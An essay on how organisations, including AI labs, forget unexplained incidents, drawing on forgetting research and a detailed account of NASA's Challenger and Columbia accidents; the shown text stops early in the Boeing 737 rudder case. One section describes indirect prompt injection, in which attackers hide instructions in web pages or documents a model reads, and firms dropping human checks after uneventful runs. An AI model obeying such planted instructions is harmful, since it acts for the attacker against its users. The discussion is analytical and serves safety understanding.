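# How AI labs and the safety field forget unexplained incidents over time

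## How organisations forget incidents, and how fast

Organisational forgetting is the loss of knowledge that an organisation once had. Researchers in management and safety science have studied it for several decades, mostly in factories, mines and drug companies, where people who no longer know about an old failure can repeat it. It is particularly relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train models on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a model can do things that its makers neither intended nor understand. An explanation may not come for years, and then only if somebody has kept enough of the evidence to look for one.

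An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted in a way its makers did not intend. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not, often by luck. Investigators look for the root cause, which is the underlying reason for an event rather than its immediate trigger. If a spark sets off an explosion in a mine, the root cause may be a ventilation plan that let gas build up.

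An incident is unexplained when nobody has established its cause. Many incidents look unexplained from outside only because the company has not said what it knows. A developer that does not say why its chatbot insulted people may have a full account of the fault on file, or its engineers may have stopped looking after a day. Such an incident is more accurately called "not publicly explained". The distinction affects what can be remembered. If the company has found the cause, its explanation can still reach a regulator or a court. Otherwise, people can preserve only the raw evidence and the awareness that the question is still open.

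### Three ways to lose an incident

Organisations forget an incident when nobody investigates it, when people come to accept it as normal, or when the record of it disappears.

A missing investigation is easy to overlook because it leaves nothing behind. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, divides learning into five steps: reporting an event, analysing it, planning corrective action, carrying that action out and checking that it worked. Learning fails if any step is missing. Two of the warning signs in the guidelines are under-reporting and analyses that stop at the direct cause. An AI developer can stop short in the same way when engineers see a model behave strangely and retrain it until the behaviour goes away, without finding out what caused it.

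*Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) defines forgetting as the unintentional loss of knowledge or practices that an organisation had acquired. Under this definition, a company cannot forget a cause it never found, but it can forget that the event happened and that nobody explained it.

Acceptance can happen even when the records are complete and the staff well informed. An anomaly recurs, no disaster follows, and people gradually stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to treat a departure from the expected as officially normal. People still know the facts but no longer see their significance. Broekema describes something similar, noting that an organisation may remember a lesson but lose its origin, context and meaning. He considers losing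 the assumptions and goals behind a technique, such as a periodic quality check, a more fundamental kind of forgetting than losing the technique itself.

The plainest form of forgetting is losing the record. This can happen in a day, when a reorganisation closes the team that kept the files, or over years, as fewer people know that the files exist. It often follows from the other two forms. When everyone regards the events in a log as normal, nobody has an obvious reason to read it, and an administrator short of storage has little reason to keep it.

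### Where memory sits and what removes it

Organisations store knowledge in their people, but also in equipment, design rules, operating procedures, databases, documents and the way they divide up work. ESReDA bases this view on some forty years of research, and disagrees with the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who wrote in 1993 that "organizations have no memory" and that "only people have memory and they move on". An organisation's memory is what it retains in its people, routines and records, and each of these fails in a different way. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, lists the main causes of loss: individuals leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete or stop working, and social networks decay.

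Staff who lived through an incident hold the fullest memory of it. Broekema argues that lessons from crises stay largely with these staff because much of what they learned is tacit. They can use it but cannot easily write it down, and some may not know they have it. When they leave, that knowledge goes with them. Many departures in a short period do more damage than the same number spread over years, because there is no time to pass anything on. Frequent changes of post within an organisation also weaken its memory, because officials who move quickly never build up much to remember.

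Routines outlast the people who devised them. A team that runs a check before every release will keep running it after its inventor has left, without anyone having to look anything up. But running the check doesn't preserve the reason for it. Once people forget that reason, the check looks like a delay, and a new manager may remove it in good faith. Reorganisation is a particular danger because it breaks up the groups that shared the habit.

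Records last longest and are the easiest to share, but they hold the least because complex lessons are hard to write down. They also help only if somebody thinks to open them. Broekema stresses the importance of what psychologists call retrieval cues, which are signs, forms, people or instructions that prompt someone to connect the present situation with something already on file. Once these cues disappear, a record may go unread for years.

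The most useful record of an AI incident is usually the transcript, which stores the instructions, reasoning, actions and results from one run of a model. Companies have ordinary reasons to delete transcripts, such as storage costs and user privacy. The model is also evidence, because reproducing odd behaviour requires the same version of the model, the same instructions and the same settings. Developers replace their models often, and if a company retires a version without keeping its files, later investigators can read about what it did but cannot run it again.

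The risk of forgetting also grows when a lesson has to pass between units. Broekema expects little forgetting when the same unit learns, stores and applies a lesson, a moderate amount when a different unit has to apply it, and a good deal when three separate units are involved. He expects the most when an outside inquiry draws the lesson and must first get it into the organisation. He reasons from earlier literature and did not measure this, but the pattern fits a large AI company well. A testing team may notice an unexplained behaviour, a security team may file the report, and a training team that has seen neither the behaviour nor the report may make the next decision that depends on the lesson.

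### The shipyard formula

The best-known attempt to put a speed on forgetting comes from shipbuilding. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American yards that built Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. Economists already knew that yards became more productive as they built more ships. The usual description of this, the learning curve, ties productivity to cumulative output, so that a ship completed three years ago counts for as much as one completed last week. Argote, Beckman and Epple let old experience fade. They wrote a yard's stock of knowledge as

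K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock in month t, q(t) is that month's output, and λ is the share of the previous month's knowledge that survives. If λ equals 1, nothing fades, and K is cumulative output, as in the ordinary learning curve. If λ is below 1, each ship counts for less with every month that passes. Researchers can't observe K directly, so they look for the value of λ at which K best predicts how much the yards produced with the labour they had. They treat a value below 1 as evidence of forgetting.

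If λ is 0.75, a yard that stops building with 100 units of knowledge has 75 left after one month, 56 after two, 42 after three, 18 after six and about 3 (100 × 0.75¹²) after a year. If the yard instead keeps building at a steady monthly output q, its stock of knowledge levels off at K = q/(1−λ), where each month's loss equals each month's gain. For λ = 0.75, that is four months' output, however long the yard has been building.

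Small changes in λ have large effects, as the same arithmetic shows for other rates of loss:

| Loss per month | λ | Left after 12 months without production | Time to lose half | Ceiling at steady output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 3% | 2.4 months | 4 months' output |
| 15% | 0.85 | 14% | 4.3 months | 7 months' output |
| 6% | 0.94 | 48% | 11 months | 17 months' output |
| 3% | 0.97 | 69% | 23 months | 33 months' output |
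| 0% | 1 | 100% | never | none |

The rates in the table are disputed. The essayist kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, who gives the 1990 result as a loss of 15% to 25% a month. Hidalgo prefers a later estimate by the economist Peter Thompson, which he puts at 3% to 6% a month, and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6% a month, but at 3% the yard would still have more than two thirds of its knowledge after a year.

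Thompson's conclusion is more sceptical than Hidalgo's account of it suggests. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used new data from primary sources at the National Archives and found rates of forgetting far below the earlier estimates, which "may well be zero". The richer data let him account for changes in what the yards were building, try other forms of the learning curve, and examine the role of labour turnover. The mix of products matters a good deal, because a yard that moves some of its effort to another type of vessel can get worse at building the original type even though nobody has forgotten anything. If λ is the only term in the formula that can explain the decline, it will be counted as lost knowledge. Estimates of how much wartime shipbuilding knowledge survives a year without production therefore range from 3% to 100%.

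Researchers have had the same argument about aircraft production. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a challenge to an influential study that had documented forgetting in Lockheed's production. The challenge came from Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. After watching an assembly line slow down, they asked whether workers and managers really forget at such times, or whether other disruptions raise costs. The evidence that organisations forget is stronger than the evidence for any single rate of forgetting. Agrawal and Muthulingam (2015), in *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, examined 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers of one car manufacturer and found that forgetting eroded the gains in quality.

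These figures may not carry over well to incidents. Thousands of people practise shipbuilding every day, so q(t) is normally large and replenishes the stock of knowledge. Serious incidents are rare, so most months add nothing and the stock only shrinks, whatever the value of λ. That suggests organisations should forget incidents faster than they forget how to build ships. But the formula describes how practised ability fades, and is of little use for written records, which do not lose a quarter of their content each month. A record remains usable until someone deletes it or the last person who knew where to find it leaves.

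### Drug companies after a serious error

Studies of accidents are more relevant, because they follow what organisations do after something has gone wrong. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) tried to explain why organisations that change after a failure so often change back. They built their theory from the loss of two NASA space shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. They argue that a serious error pushes an organisation towards safety and pulls attention and money away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. As the memory of the error weakens, the organisation returns to those aims, and the conditions for another error return.

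They then tested the theory on every pharmaceutical firm that introduced a drug in the United States with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval between 1997 and 2004. Of 146 companies, 48 (33%) had a serious drug error in the period, according to a university release, UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). Such errors can lead to a company withdrawing a drug on safety grounds, the FDA refusing to approve one, or a new boxed warning on the label. The researchers measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and scientific articles connected with new clinical trials. After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more testing and published more trial articles, but this caution declined over time.

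Polidoro reports that "no single data point in our entire sample" supported earlier scholars' view that a company can excel at two competing aims at once. The companies swung between safety and other aims instead of balancing them. The researchers name several pressures that push companies away from safety: staff turnover, new executives, reorganisation, tension with investors, and the complacency that grows during a long stretch without a serious error. The media, lobby groups and government agencies push them back towards it, especially just after a disaster.

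Patents and trial articles show where a company was putting its effort, but not what its staff knew. A firm whose testing falls back to the old level may have forgotten the error, or its managers may remember it and have decided that the danger is over. The result for the next patient could be the same either way, but better records would help only a firm that had forgotten.

*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, a simulation study by the Virginia Tech engineers Liu and Triantis, also treats knowledge as a stock that grows and shrinks, but its rate of loss depends on attention to safety instead of being constant as in the shipyard formula. Knowledge rises when attention is above it and falls when attention is below it. A serious error raises attention, which then fades, and knowledge falls after a delay. If this is the better model, an organisation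 that kept its attention up would lose no knowledge. The model contains no new data, so it can only show what follows from its assumptions. In the simulation, firms with a strong emphasis on safety have fewer errors and therefore gain less of the knowledge that comes from failure.

### Coal mines after a death

If memory of an accident protects people, accident rates should fall after a disaster and then slowly rise again. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, looked for this pattern in fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. He found that organisations learn to prevent disasters from both their own disasters and those of others, and that they learn from disasters through different mechanisms than from minor accidents.

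According to BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident lowers the likelihood of another by about 85%, but this protection fades and is gone after five years. For example, a hypothetical mine with a 10% chance of a fatal accident in a given period would drop to 1.5% just after a death and return to 10% five years later. The university published these results two years after the collapse of the Crandall Canyon mine, which killed nine people, so by Madsen's figures, part of any protection that followed that disaster had already faded.

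Deaths are a better outcome to study than patents, because safety work exists to prevent them and they are hard to hide. But they measure memory only indirectly. A mine may become safer after a death because its managers have understood what went wrong, or because inspectors visit more often and everyone is frightened. Fear and extra inspections would also fade over time, so the curve would look much the same in either case.

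Knowledge gained from failure seems to last longer than knowledge gained from success. Liu and Triantis cite a 2010 study by Madsen and Vinit Desai that found this pattern in orbital rocket launches. The effect may do little to preserve knowledge of unexplained AI incidents because, unlike a lost rocket, a model that behaves strangely and then returns to normal has, for most purposes, succeeded.

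### What staff remember

Barry Throness took real incidents from his own company's safety database and interviewed employees about what they remembered. *How to Communicate Accidents*, a guidance page from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, summarises the 2013 results. After three years, employees had almost completely forgotten an incident, and the few who still remembered it had either been directly involved or been responsible for the corrective work afterwards. The others had forgotten it even where the company had described the incident at length in writing and redesigned its training.

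This is the only one of the studies that tested memory itself, and the narrowest, since it covers a single company. The summary comes from a communications firm that recommends dramatic illustrations as the cure, so the firm benefits if text appears to work badly. The finding about who remembers is more useful than the figure of three years. It suggests that people remember an event if they took part in the repair, but not if they only read about it. This is consistent with Broekema's view that people keep lessons alive through practice, exercises and storytelling. If so, an incident that nobody investigates leaves neither a finding nor a group of people who will remember it because they spent months on the repair.

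Throness could ask only about incidents that somebody had entered in the database. The other studies also used only events already on record. Economists counted ships, Madsen counted fatal accidents, and Haunschild and her colleagues counted drug errors that had become public through a regulator or a withdrawal. None of this research measured how quickly an organisation forgets an event whose cause nobody found, or how many events were never recorded, and none of it looked at AI developers. The rates it reports are best read as rough guides, taken from conditions where remembering was easier. The failures were visible and often had a known cause, and in mining and medicine an outside authority was watching. An anomaly at an AI company with none of these advantages would probably be forgotten faster, although no one has shown this.

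### The case for forgetting

Some scholars think forgetting can also benefit an organisation. In a 2004 paper quoted by Liu and Triantis, Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips define forgetting as "the loss, voluntary or otherwise, of organizational knowledge". This definition is wider than Broekema's, which excludes anything deliberate, and it covers organisations that discard knowledge because they are better off without it. Broekema, citing the same two scholars, agrees that forgetting can be useful, because lessons go out of date, some routines never worked well, and some experiences leave an organisation timid in ways that no longer help it. He reserves "amnesia" for the harmful condition in which an organisation is structurally unable to retain critical knowledge.

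A more practical argument is that a good safety team deliberately drops most minor anomalies. Liu and Triantis build their model on the premise, which goes back to Herbert Simon, that the members of an organisation can attend to only so much, and that not all experience turns into knowledge. A company that runs a model millions of times a day will see more oddities than its staff could trace to a root cause. If engineers fully investigated each one, the serious cases would wait in the same queue as the trivial ones. Keeping every lesson also causes problems later because, as Broekema notes, having too many makes it harder to find the right one under stress.

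Limited attention is a good reason not to investigate every incident, but a weaker reason for losing the record. Storing a transcript with a short note that nobody knows the cause takes far less effort than an investigation, and it lets someone with better tools or a second example investigate later. Overload is then partly a problem of searching, which an incident database (an organised collection of records meant for later use) is supposed to make easier.

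It is also hard to decide which incidents are minor. When engineers know a fault's cause, they can easily judge how bad it could get. When the fault is unexplained, they have only the harm it happened to do, which may be none, and a near miss can leave the same traces as a harmless glitch. ESReDA adds that disasters in most hazardous industries are too rare for organisations to wait for them, so they have to learn from the far more numerous events that did not become disasters. Madsen drew a similar lesson from coal mines. The recommendations BYU reports include paying closer attention to learning from minor accidents, which a team short of time would be most inclined to ignore.

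## NASA's shuttle: how known faults came to count as normal

NASA's space shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011 and lost two crews of seven, aboard Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Engineers had seen the fault behind each accident on many earlier flights. Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance from the Challenger accident and later worked on the official investigation of the Columbia accident.

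### Damage to the booster seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick. The second ring was a backup in case the first leaked, and engineers relied on a layer of putty to keep burning gas away from both. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

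The first warning came from a test in 1977, four years before the shuttle flew. Engineers pumped water into a booster case at about one and a half times its firing pressure. The design analysis had predicted that the joint would close, but it bent open, which took pressure off the seals. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would matter much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos, in 1978 and 1979, that a superior signed. The first warned of catastrophic failure, and the commission found no reply to either.

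Damage to the O-rings first appeared in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Hot gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm), the deepest erosion ever found on a ring between segments of a recovered booster. Staff did not report it at the top-level review before the next launch. They also gave it no number in Marshall's problem-tracking system, although they numbered other anomalies.

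In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. They moved the joint from category "1R" (critical, with a backup) to category "1" (critical, without a backup). The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, the vehicle and the crew. NASA's rules required such a system to survive a single failure, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed the backup would work in all but the worst cases, and some documents carried the old category long afterwards.

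### Vaughan's five steps

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) describes a sequence that NASA repeated as the damage recurred. When a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk, and flew the shuttle. When the next sign appeared, the same people compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

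The commission's history of the seals contains at least three rounds that fit this description:

| Step | After the flight of February 1984 | After the flight of January 1985 | After the flight of late April 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of danger | Erosion of two primary rings | Hot gas passes primary rings; first heat damage to a backup | A primary ring never seals; gas erodes the backup |
| Admission of risk | Thiokol files a problem report and Marshall tracks it | Marshall's booster manager orders a recap of all past erosion | Marshall imposes a "launch constraint" |
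| Review | Engineers calculate the deepest possible erosion | Thiokol presents its fullest analysis so far and names cold as a factor | Engineers blame a weak leak test |
| Decision | Headquarters accepts "some O-ring erosion" | Headquarters calls the risk acceptable | The booster manager waives the constraint |
| Launch | 6 April 1984 | 12 April 1985 | 29 July 1985 |

The reviews included serious engineering work. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by no more than 90 thousandths of an inch. In a laboratory test, a ring missing 95 thousandths still held against more pressure than a firing motor produces. This gave a safety margin of about 5%, and erosion, which the design did not allow, now had a permitted range. An entry in Marshall's tracking system included the conclusion that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches".

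Engineers had also traced the erosion to small holes in the putty, through which a jet of hot gas could strike one spot on a ring. They knew that some of these holes came from their own leak test, in which technicians pumped air into the joint before launch to check the seal. But at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so Thiokol recommended a higher-pressure test and NASA agreed. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% when technicians doubled the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% when they doubled it again.

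The seal damage therefore always had a partial explanation. People could name a probable cause and show that they were acting on it, which probably made the damage easier to accept. But the commission found that before the accident neither organisation fully understood how the joint sealed.

The flight in late April 1985 should have cast doubt on the calculation. Gas eroded a primary ring in a nozzle joint by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, later testified that the model had assumed the primary ring would seal, but this one never did. He and his colleagues concluded that the older, weaker leak test had missed a bad seal and that the stronger test would detect any future ones. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints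 between segments was suspect too. Marshall had placed no launch constraint on those joints.

### How the problem left the tracking system

A launch constraint was supposed to hold until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy took it to mean only that the problem had to be discussed before each launch, and he waived it six times in a row. Meanwhile, memos from Thiokol's engineers grew more desperate. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned management that a failure between segments could kill people, and in October Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal task force with "HELP!"

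In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although the task force was still looking for a repair. One of Thiokol's engineers, Brian Russell, had listed 17 reasons for closing it. Asked why he would close a problem that nobody had fixed, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He told the commission that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear problems that had been open for six months or more.

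On 23 January 1986, staff at Marshall entered the words "problem is considered closed" on the reports. Mulloy testified that this was a mistake, because he had already decided to keep the problem open. Quality staff normally told each readiness review which problems were open, but because of the entry, their system showed nothing to raise. Challenger launched five days later. The commission traced its loss to the destruction of the seals in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

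After years of acceptance, the open file on the seals seemed unnecessary, and an administrator closed it. The commission also criticised the practice of tracking only anomalies outside previous experience, because it allowed major problems to drop out of the reporting system. Under that rule, a fault becomes less likely to get attention the more often it happens.

Challenger was also lost partly because people did not put together evidence they already had. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol's engineers found that a ring at 100°F (38°C) kept its contact with the metal as the gap widened, while a ring at 50°F (10°C) had not regained contact after ten minutes. The night before the launch, they warned that cold could stiffen the rings. Managers compared the temperatures of only the flights that had shown damage, and saw no pattern. When the flights without damage are included, counting only the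 joints between segments, gas had damaged the seals on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F (−1°C).

### Whether the engineers followed the rules

Vaughan used "normalisation of deviance" to describe how NASA staff came to accept hardware that did not behave as the design required, even though they were following the rules. People often use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite, that staff got away with breaking rules until the habit spread. Vaughan's 1996 book set out to overturn the conventional story of Challenger, in which managers under pressure knowingly overrode the engineers. In a later chapter for a history of spaceflight published by NASA (2006), Vaughan writes that staff believed the anomalies were no threat because, "having followed all the rules", they were convinced they had done everything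 possible.

Vaughan explains their confidence by the order in which the evidence reached them. Some signals were mixed, because the two flights of October and November 1984 came back with undamaged seals, which suggested that the trouble was under control. Others were weak, such as the damage of January 1985, which followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Nobody expected that to happen again soon. Finally the signals became routine, as eight of the nine flights in 1985 showed some damage or heating of the rings. A fault that appears on nearly every successful flight starts to look like part of how the machine works. In Vaughan's account, budget and schedule pressure also mattered, but they affected decisions through the culture. NASA did halt flights for faults that everyone recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not halt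 them for a full study of an ambiguous fault.

The commission's evidence supports most of this, with some exceptions. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but it did not report this one. The 1983 waiver bypassed the control board's formal meeting, although board representatives signed it. Staff never logged the 1981 erosion in the tracking system. These lapses did not amount to launching in defiance of a ban, because a waiver was a legitimate procedure and Mulloy had the authority to grant one. But the rules for passing bad news upwards worked much less well than the rules for clearing a flight. In February 1985 an 18-page briefing that discussed the cold had shrunk to one page by the time it reached headquarters, and that page did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this loss of information between layers of an organisation "structural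 secrecy".

The remedy depends on whether staff broke the rules. Stricter enforcement might have saved Challenger if they did, but it would have led to the same launch if they reached the decision by following procedure. Vaughan argues that the usual response to an accident, repairing the part and correcting the individuals, leaves the organisational causes in place.

### Foam, and the loss of Columbia

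The second shuttle accident began when insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the orbiter. The design specifications did not allow this, just as they did not allow burnt seals. But NASA had expected launch and flight to damage some of the thousands of tiles that protected the orbiter from re-entry heat, and had budgeted to replace them. When the first shuttle returned in 1981 with tile damage from foam, staff classed it as a maintenance problem.

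The label determined what people asked about a fault, because a flight hazard has to be shown to be safe before the next launch, whereas a maintenance problem needs only a repair crew and enough time. Over the years, officials moved both the seals and the foam into less serious categories in NASA's risk rankings. Vaughan notes that engineers wrote a series of worried memos about the seals but none about the foam, even as the foam strikes became more serious. The foam had been considered routine from the start, and apparently it never alarmed anyone enough to write one.

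In January 2003 a piece of foam hit Columbia's wing, and on 1 February the orbiter broke up during re-entry. A few days later the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar-sized piece and discounted foam as the likely cause, saying "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) described a "pattern of acceptance" throughout NASA, in which the agency tolerated the foam without enough engineering justification and the safety staff who should have objected stayed silent.

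Part of the problem was forgetting in a more literal sense. Engineers at Boeing used a computer model called Crater to predict what a foam strike would do to the orbiter. Brown, a historian of technology at MIT whose work appears in the same NASA volume, found that they did not know the model's limits because the computer had taken over work that engineers once did by hand. As in Broekema's example of the quality check, they still used the tool but no longer knew the assumptions behind it.

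The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of Challenger. The agency had redesigned the booster joint, and no seal failed again in the same way. But it did not retain the more general lesson, that a series of safe landings can persuade competent people to accept a fault they do not understand. Haunschild and colleagues treat the two accidents as part of a cycle of learning and forgetting. By the board's account, however, NASA may never have learned the general lesson, rather than learned and forgotten it. The board's agreement with Vaughan is also less independent than it looks, because Vaughan was on its staff and wrote most of the chapter comparing the accidents. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how the theory reached the investigation and credits analogy with starting the process.

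NASA records lessons from earlier projects in a searchable database, the Lessons Learned Information System. In 2012 the agency's Inspector General reported that programme and project managers seldom consulted it or added to it. Heavier use might not have helped with foam, because someone who believes that foam damage is a maintenance matter has no reason to search for entries on booster seals. The resemblance between the two problems became obvious only after Columbia.

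### How a lucky escape changes a decision

Vaughan's evidence is historical, so it cannot show whether past success made people bolder or whether they would have taken the same risks anyway. Two business school researchers, Dillon and Tinsley, tested this directly in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They first gave participants an account of a project manager whose decisions ended in success, failure, or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. The participants, who included students, NASA employees and contractors, rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

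In the second set of experiments, people made the decision themselves. Everyone saw data on the chance of failure, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. In one version, students planned the daily operations of a Mars rover that might damage its wheels, with a payoff that depended on their choices. Those who read about near misses took the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure, rather than sensibly revising the odds after good news.

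Good news does justify some revision, and it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a fault is mild, with a 1% chance of destroying each flight, or severe, with a 10% chance. After n safe flights, the probability that the fault is severe is

P(severe) = 0.9ⁿ / (0.9ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ)

One safe flight lowers the probability that the fault is severe from 50% to 48%, because a shuttle with a severe fault would still return safely nine times in ten. The probability falls to 28% after 10 safe flights and to 9% after 24, the number that preceded the loss of Challenger. A long run of safe flights is therefore real evidence that the fault is not severe, but a single flight adds very little.

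The calculation also assumes that all the flights had similar conditions. The coldest of the 24 had launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), so the earlier successes offered little reassurance about a launch at 31°F. And the calculation counts only whether the shuttle came back, ignoring its condition, although a booster that returns with a burnt seal should worry engineers more than one that returns clean.

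Near misses can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied natural hazards such as hurricanes and found that much depends on how people interpret an escape. Those who see a disaster that did not happen take more risk afterwards, while those who see a disaster that almost happened take more care. An organisation can therefore influence its own memory fairly easily, because the person who writes up an incident chooses between the two descriptions. Marshall's first entries on the 1984 erosion included the phrase "Remedial action-none required".

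### The objection from hindsight

After a fatal accident, any accepted risk that caused it looks like deviance. Vaughan reports that many of the shuttle's parts had anomalies on every mission. Managers accepted most of these anomalies, and most did no harm. A study that works backwards from two disasters will find warnings before both, but it cannot show how many similar warnings were not followed by a disaster. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, shows how strongly hindsight can affect judgment. In its summary, the Challenger commission decided that managers "had known (or should have known)" of the danger and had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

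Vaughan accepts much of this, and warns against "the luxuries of retrospection". In the NASA chapter, each decision makes sense given what people knew at the time. That is fair to the people involved, but it raises a difficulty for the concept of normalisation. If every step was reasonable when it was taken, it is hard to say what an engineer in 1984 could have looked for to notice that anything was going wrong.

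The danger from the seals can be shown without hindsight. Thiokol had said in advance how deep erosion could go, and in 1985 a flight exceeded that limit by a wide margin. The flights continued, and the July 1985 briefing to headquarters did not mention how far the damage had exceeded the prediction. Anyone who had both numbers could have seen the problem before Challenger launched, and Boisjoly and Ebeling did recognise the danger before the accident. This is harder to show for foam because there were no worried memos at the time, although the strikes did violate written specifications. A practical sign of normalisation is that an organisation sets a limit before an event and moves or ignores it afterwards.

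### Unreliable output at AI companies

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI, arguing that vendors and their customers treat language models' output as reliable, predictable and safe even though they know the models do not follow instructions consistently. The danger is greatest when someone tries to mislead the model, as in indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Yet more and more systems let a model's output trigger consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, so organisations relax or drop human checks and, in Rehberger's words, "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

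Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed the argument of Rehberger's essay in a blog post of the same name, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a case of real economic harm that made headlines. The post explains deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". This popular meaning leaves out the conformity that Vaughan thought most important.

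The AI companies most resemble NASA in their reasoning. The companies Rehberger describes and NASA's managers both took a run of good results as proof of safety, the error that Dillon and Tinsley produced in the laboratory. The AI companies have less excuse in one respect, because they face attackers who look for weaknesses, while the shuttle's seals faced only the weather. A million ordinary sessions are good evidence of how often a model makes ordinary mistakes, but they are almost no evidence of what it will do when someone tries to deceive it, just as launches in warm weather were poor evidence of how the seals would perform in the cold.

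The comparison is loose in other ways. NASA's specifications allowed no erosion, so everyone could agree that the seals had departed from them. Language models have no equivalent specification of which outputs are within tolerance, because their makers did not design their behaviour part by part. Rehberger measures the companies against what experts know about the technology, which is a reasonable but more debatable standard. Many of the risks are also smaller. A firm that lets a model sort its email and occasionally loses a message may have weighed that risk and accepted it. Calling that deviance would treat a considered decision as misconduct, the same mistake people make in hindsight after a disaster. The argument is much stronger for systems that can move money, delete files or run commands on other people's computers.

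The AI cases differ most from NASA's in the evidence available. Vaughan worked through years of memos and review documents, and the Challenger commission could question managers under oath. Rehberger describes a trend visible from outside, without access to the meetings where companies decided to remove a check. A company that drops human oversight because "it worked last time" may have done so after a careful series of reviews like NASA's or without any review, and outsiders cannot tell which by looking at the product. To judge a decision such as OpenAI's in 2026 to let an evaluation continue, they would need to know what limit the company had set beforehand, who noticed that the system had crossed it, and why those in charge said they went on.

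## The Boeing 737 rudder: an unexplained crash that was solved ten years later

NASA's engineers always had a probable cause for the damage to the booster seals. When the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated an airliner crash at Colorado Springs in 1991, it found two possible causes and could not choose between them. The Board stated this in its official verdict, then replaced that verdict ten years later with one that identified a cause. The NTSB describes itself as an independent federal agency that must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. It can recommend changes to an aircraft but cannot order them. In this case it made its recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry.

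### Flight 585 and the first verdict

On 3 March 1991 United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, was lining up to land when it rolled to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically. All 25 people on board died. According to the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001), crews had twice reported in the week before the crash that the rudder (the upright panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right) was moving by itself. Mechanics replaced a part each time, but both discarded parts worked normally when investigators later tested them, so the repairs had probably missed the fault. A loose wire could explain the earlier movements, but it affected a system that could turn the rudder only 2 degrees, too little to bring down an aircraft.

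The other possible cause was the weather. Strong winds crossing mountains can produce a rotor, a tube of air that spins about a horizontal axis, and a violent one might have rolled the aircraft over. The flight recorder's data could not show whether the rudder or a rotor was responsible, because it included heading, altitude, airspeed, vertical acceleration and whether a pilot was pressing the radio switch, but not the rudder's position or how far the aircraft had rolled.

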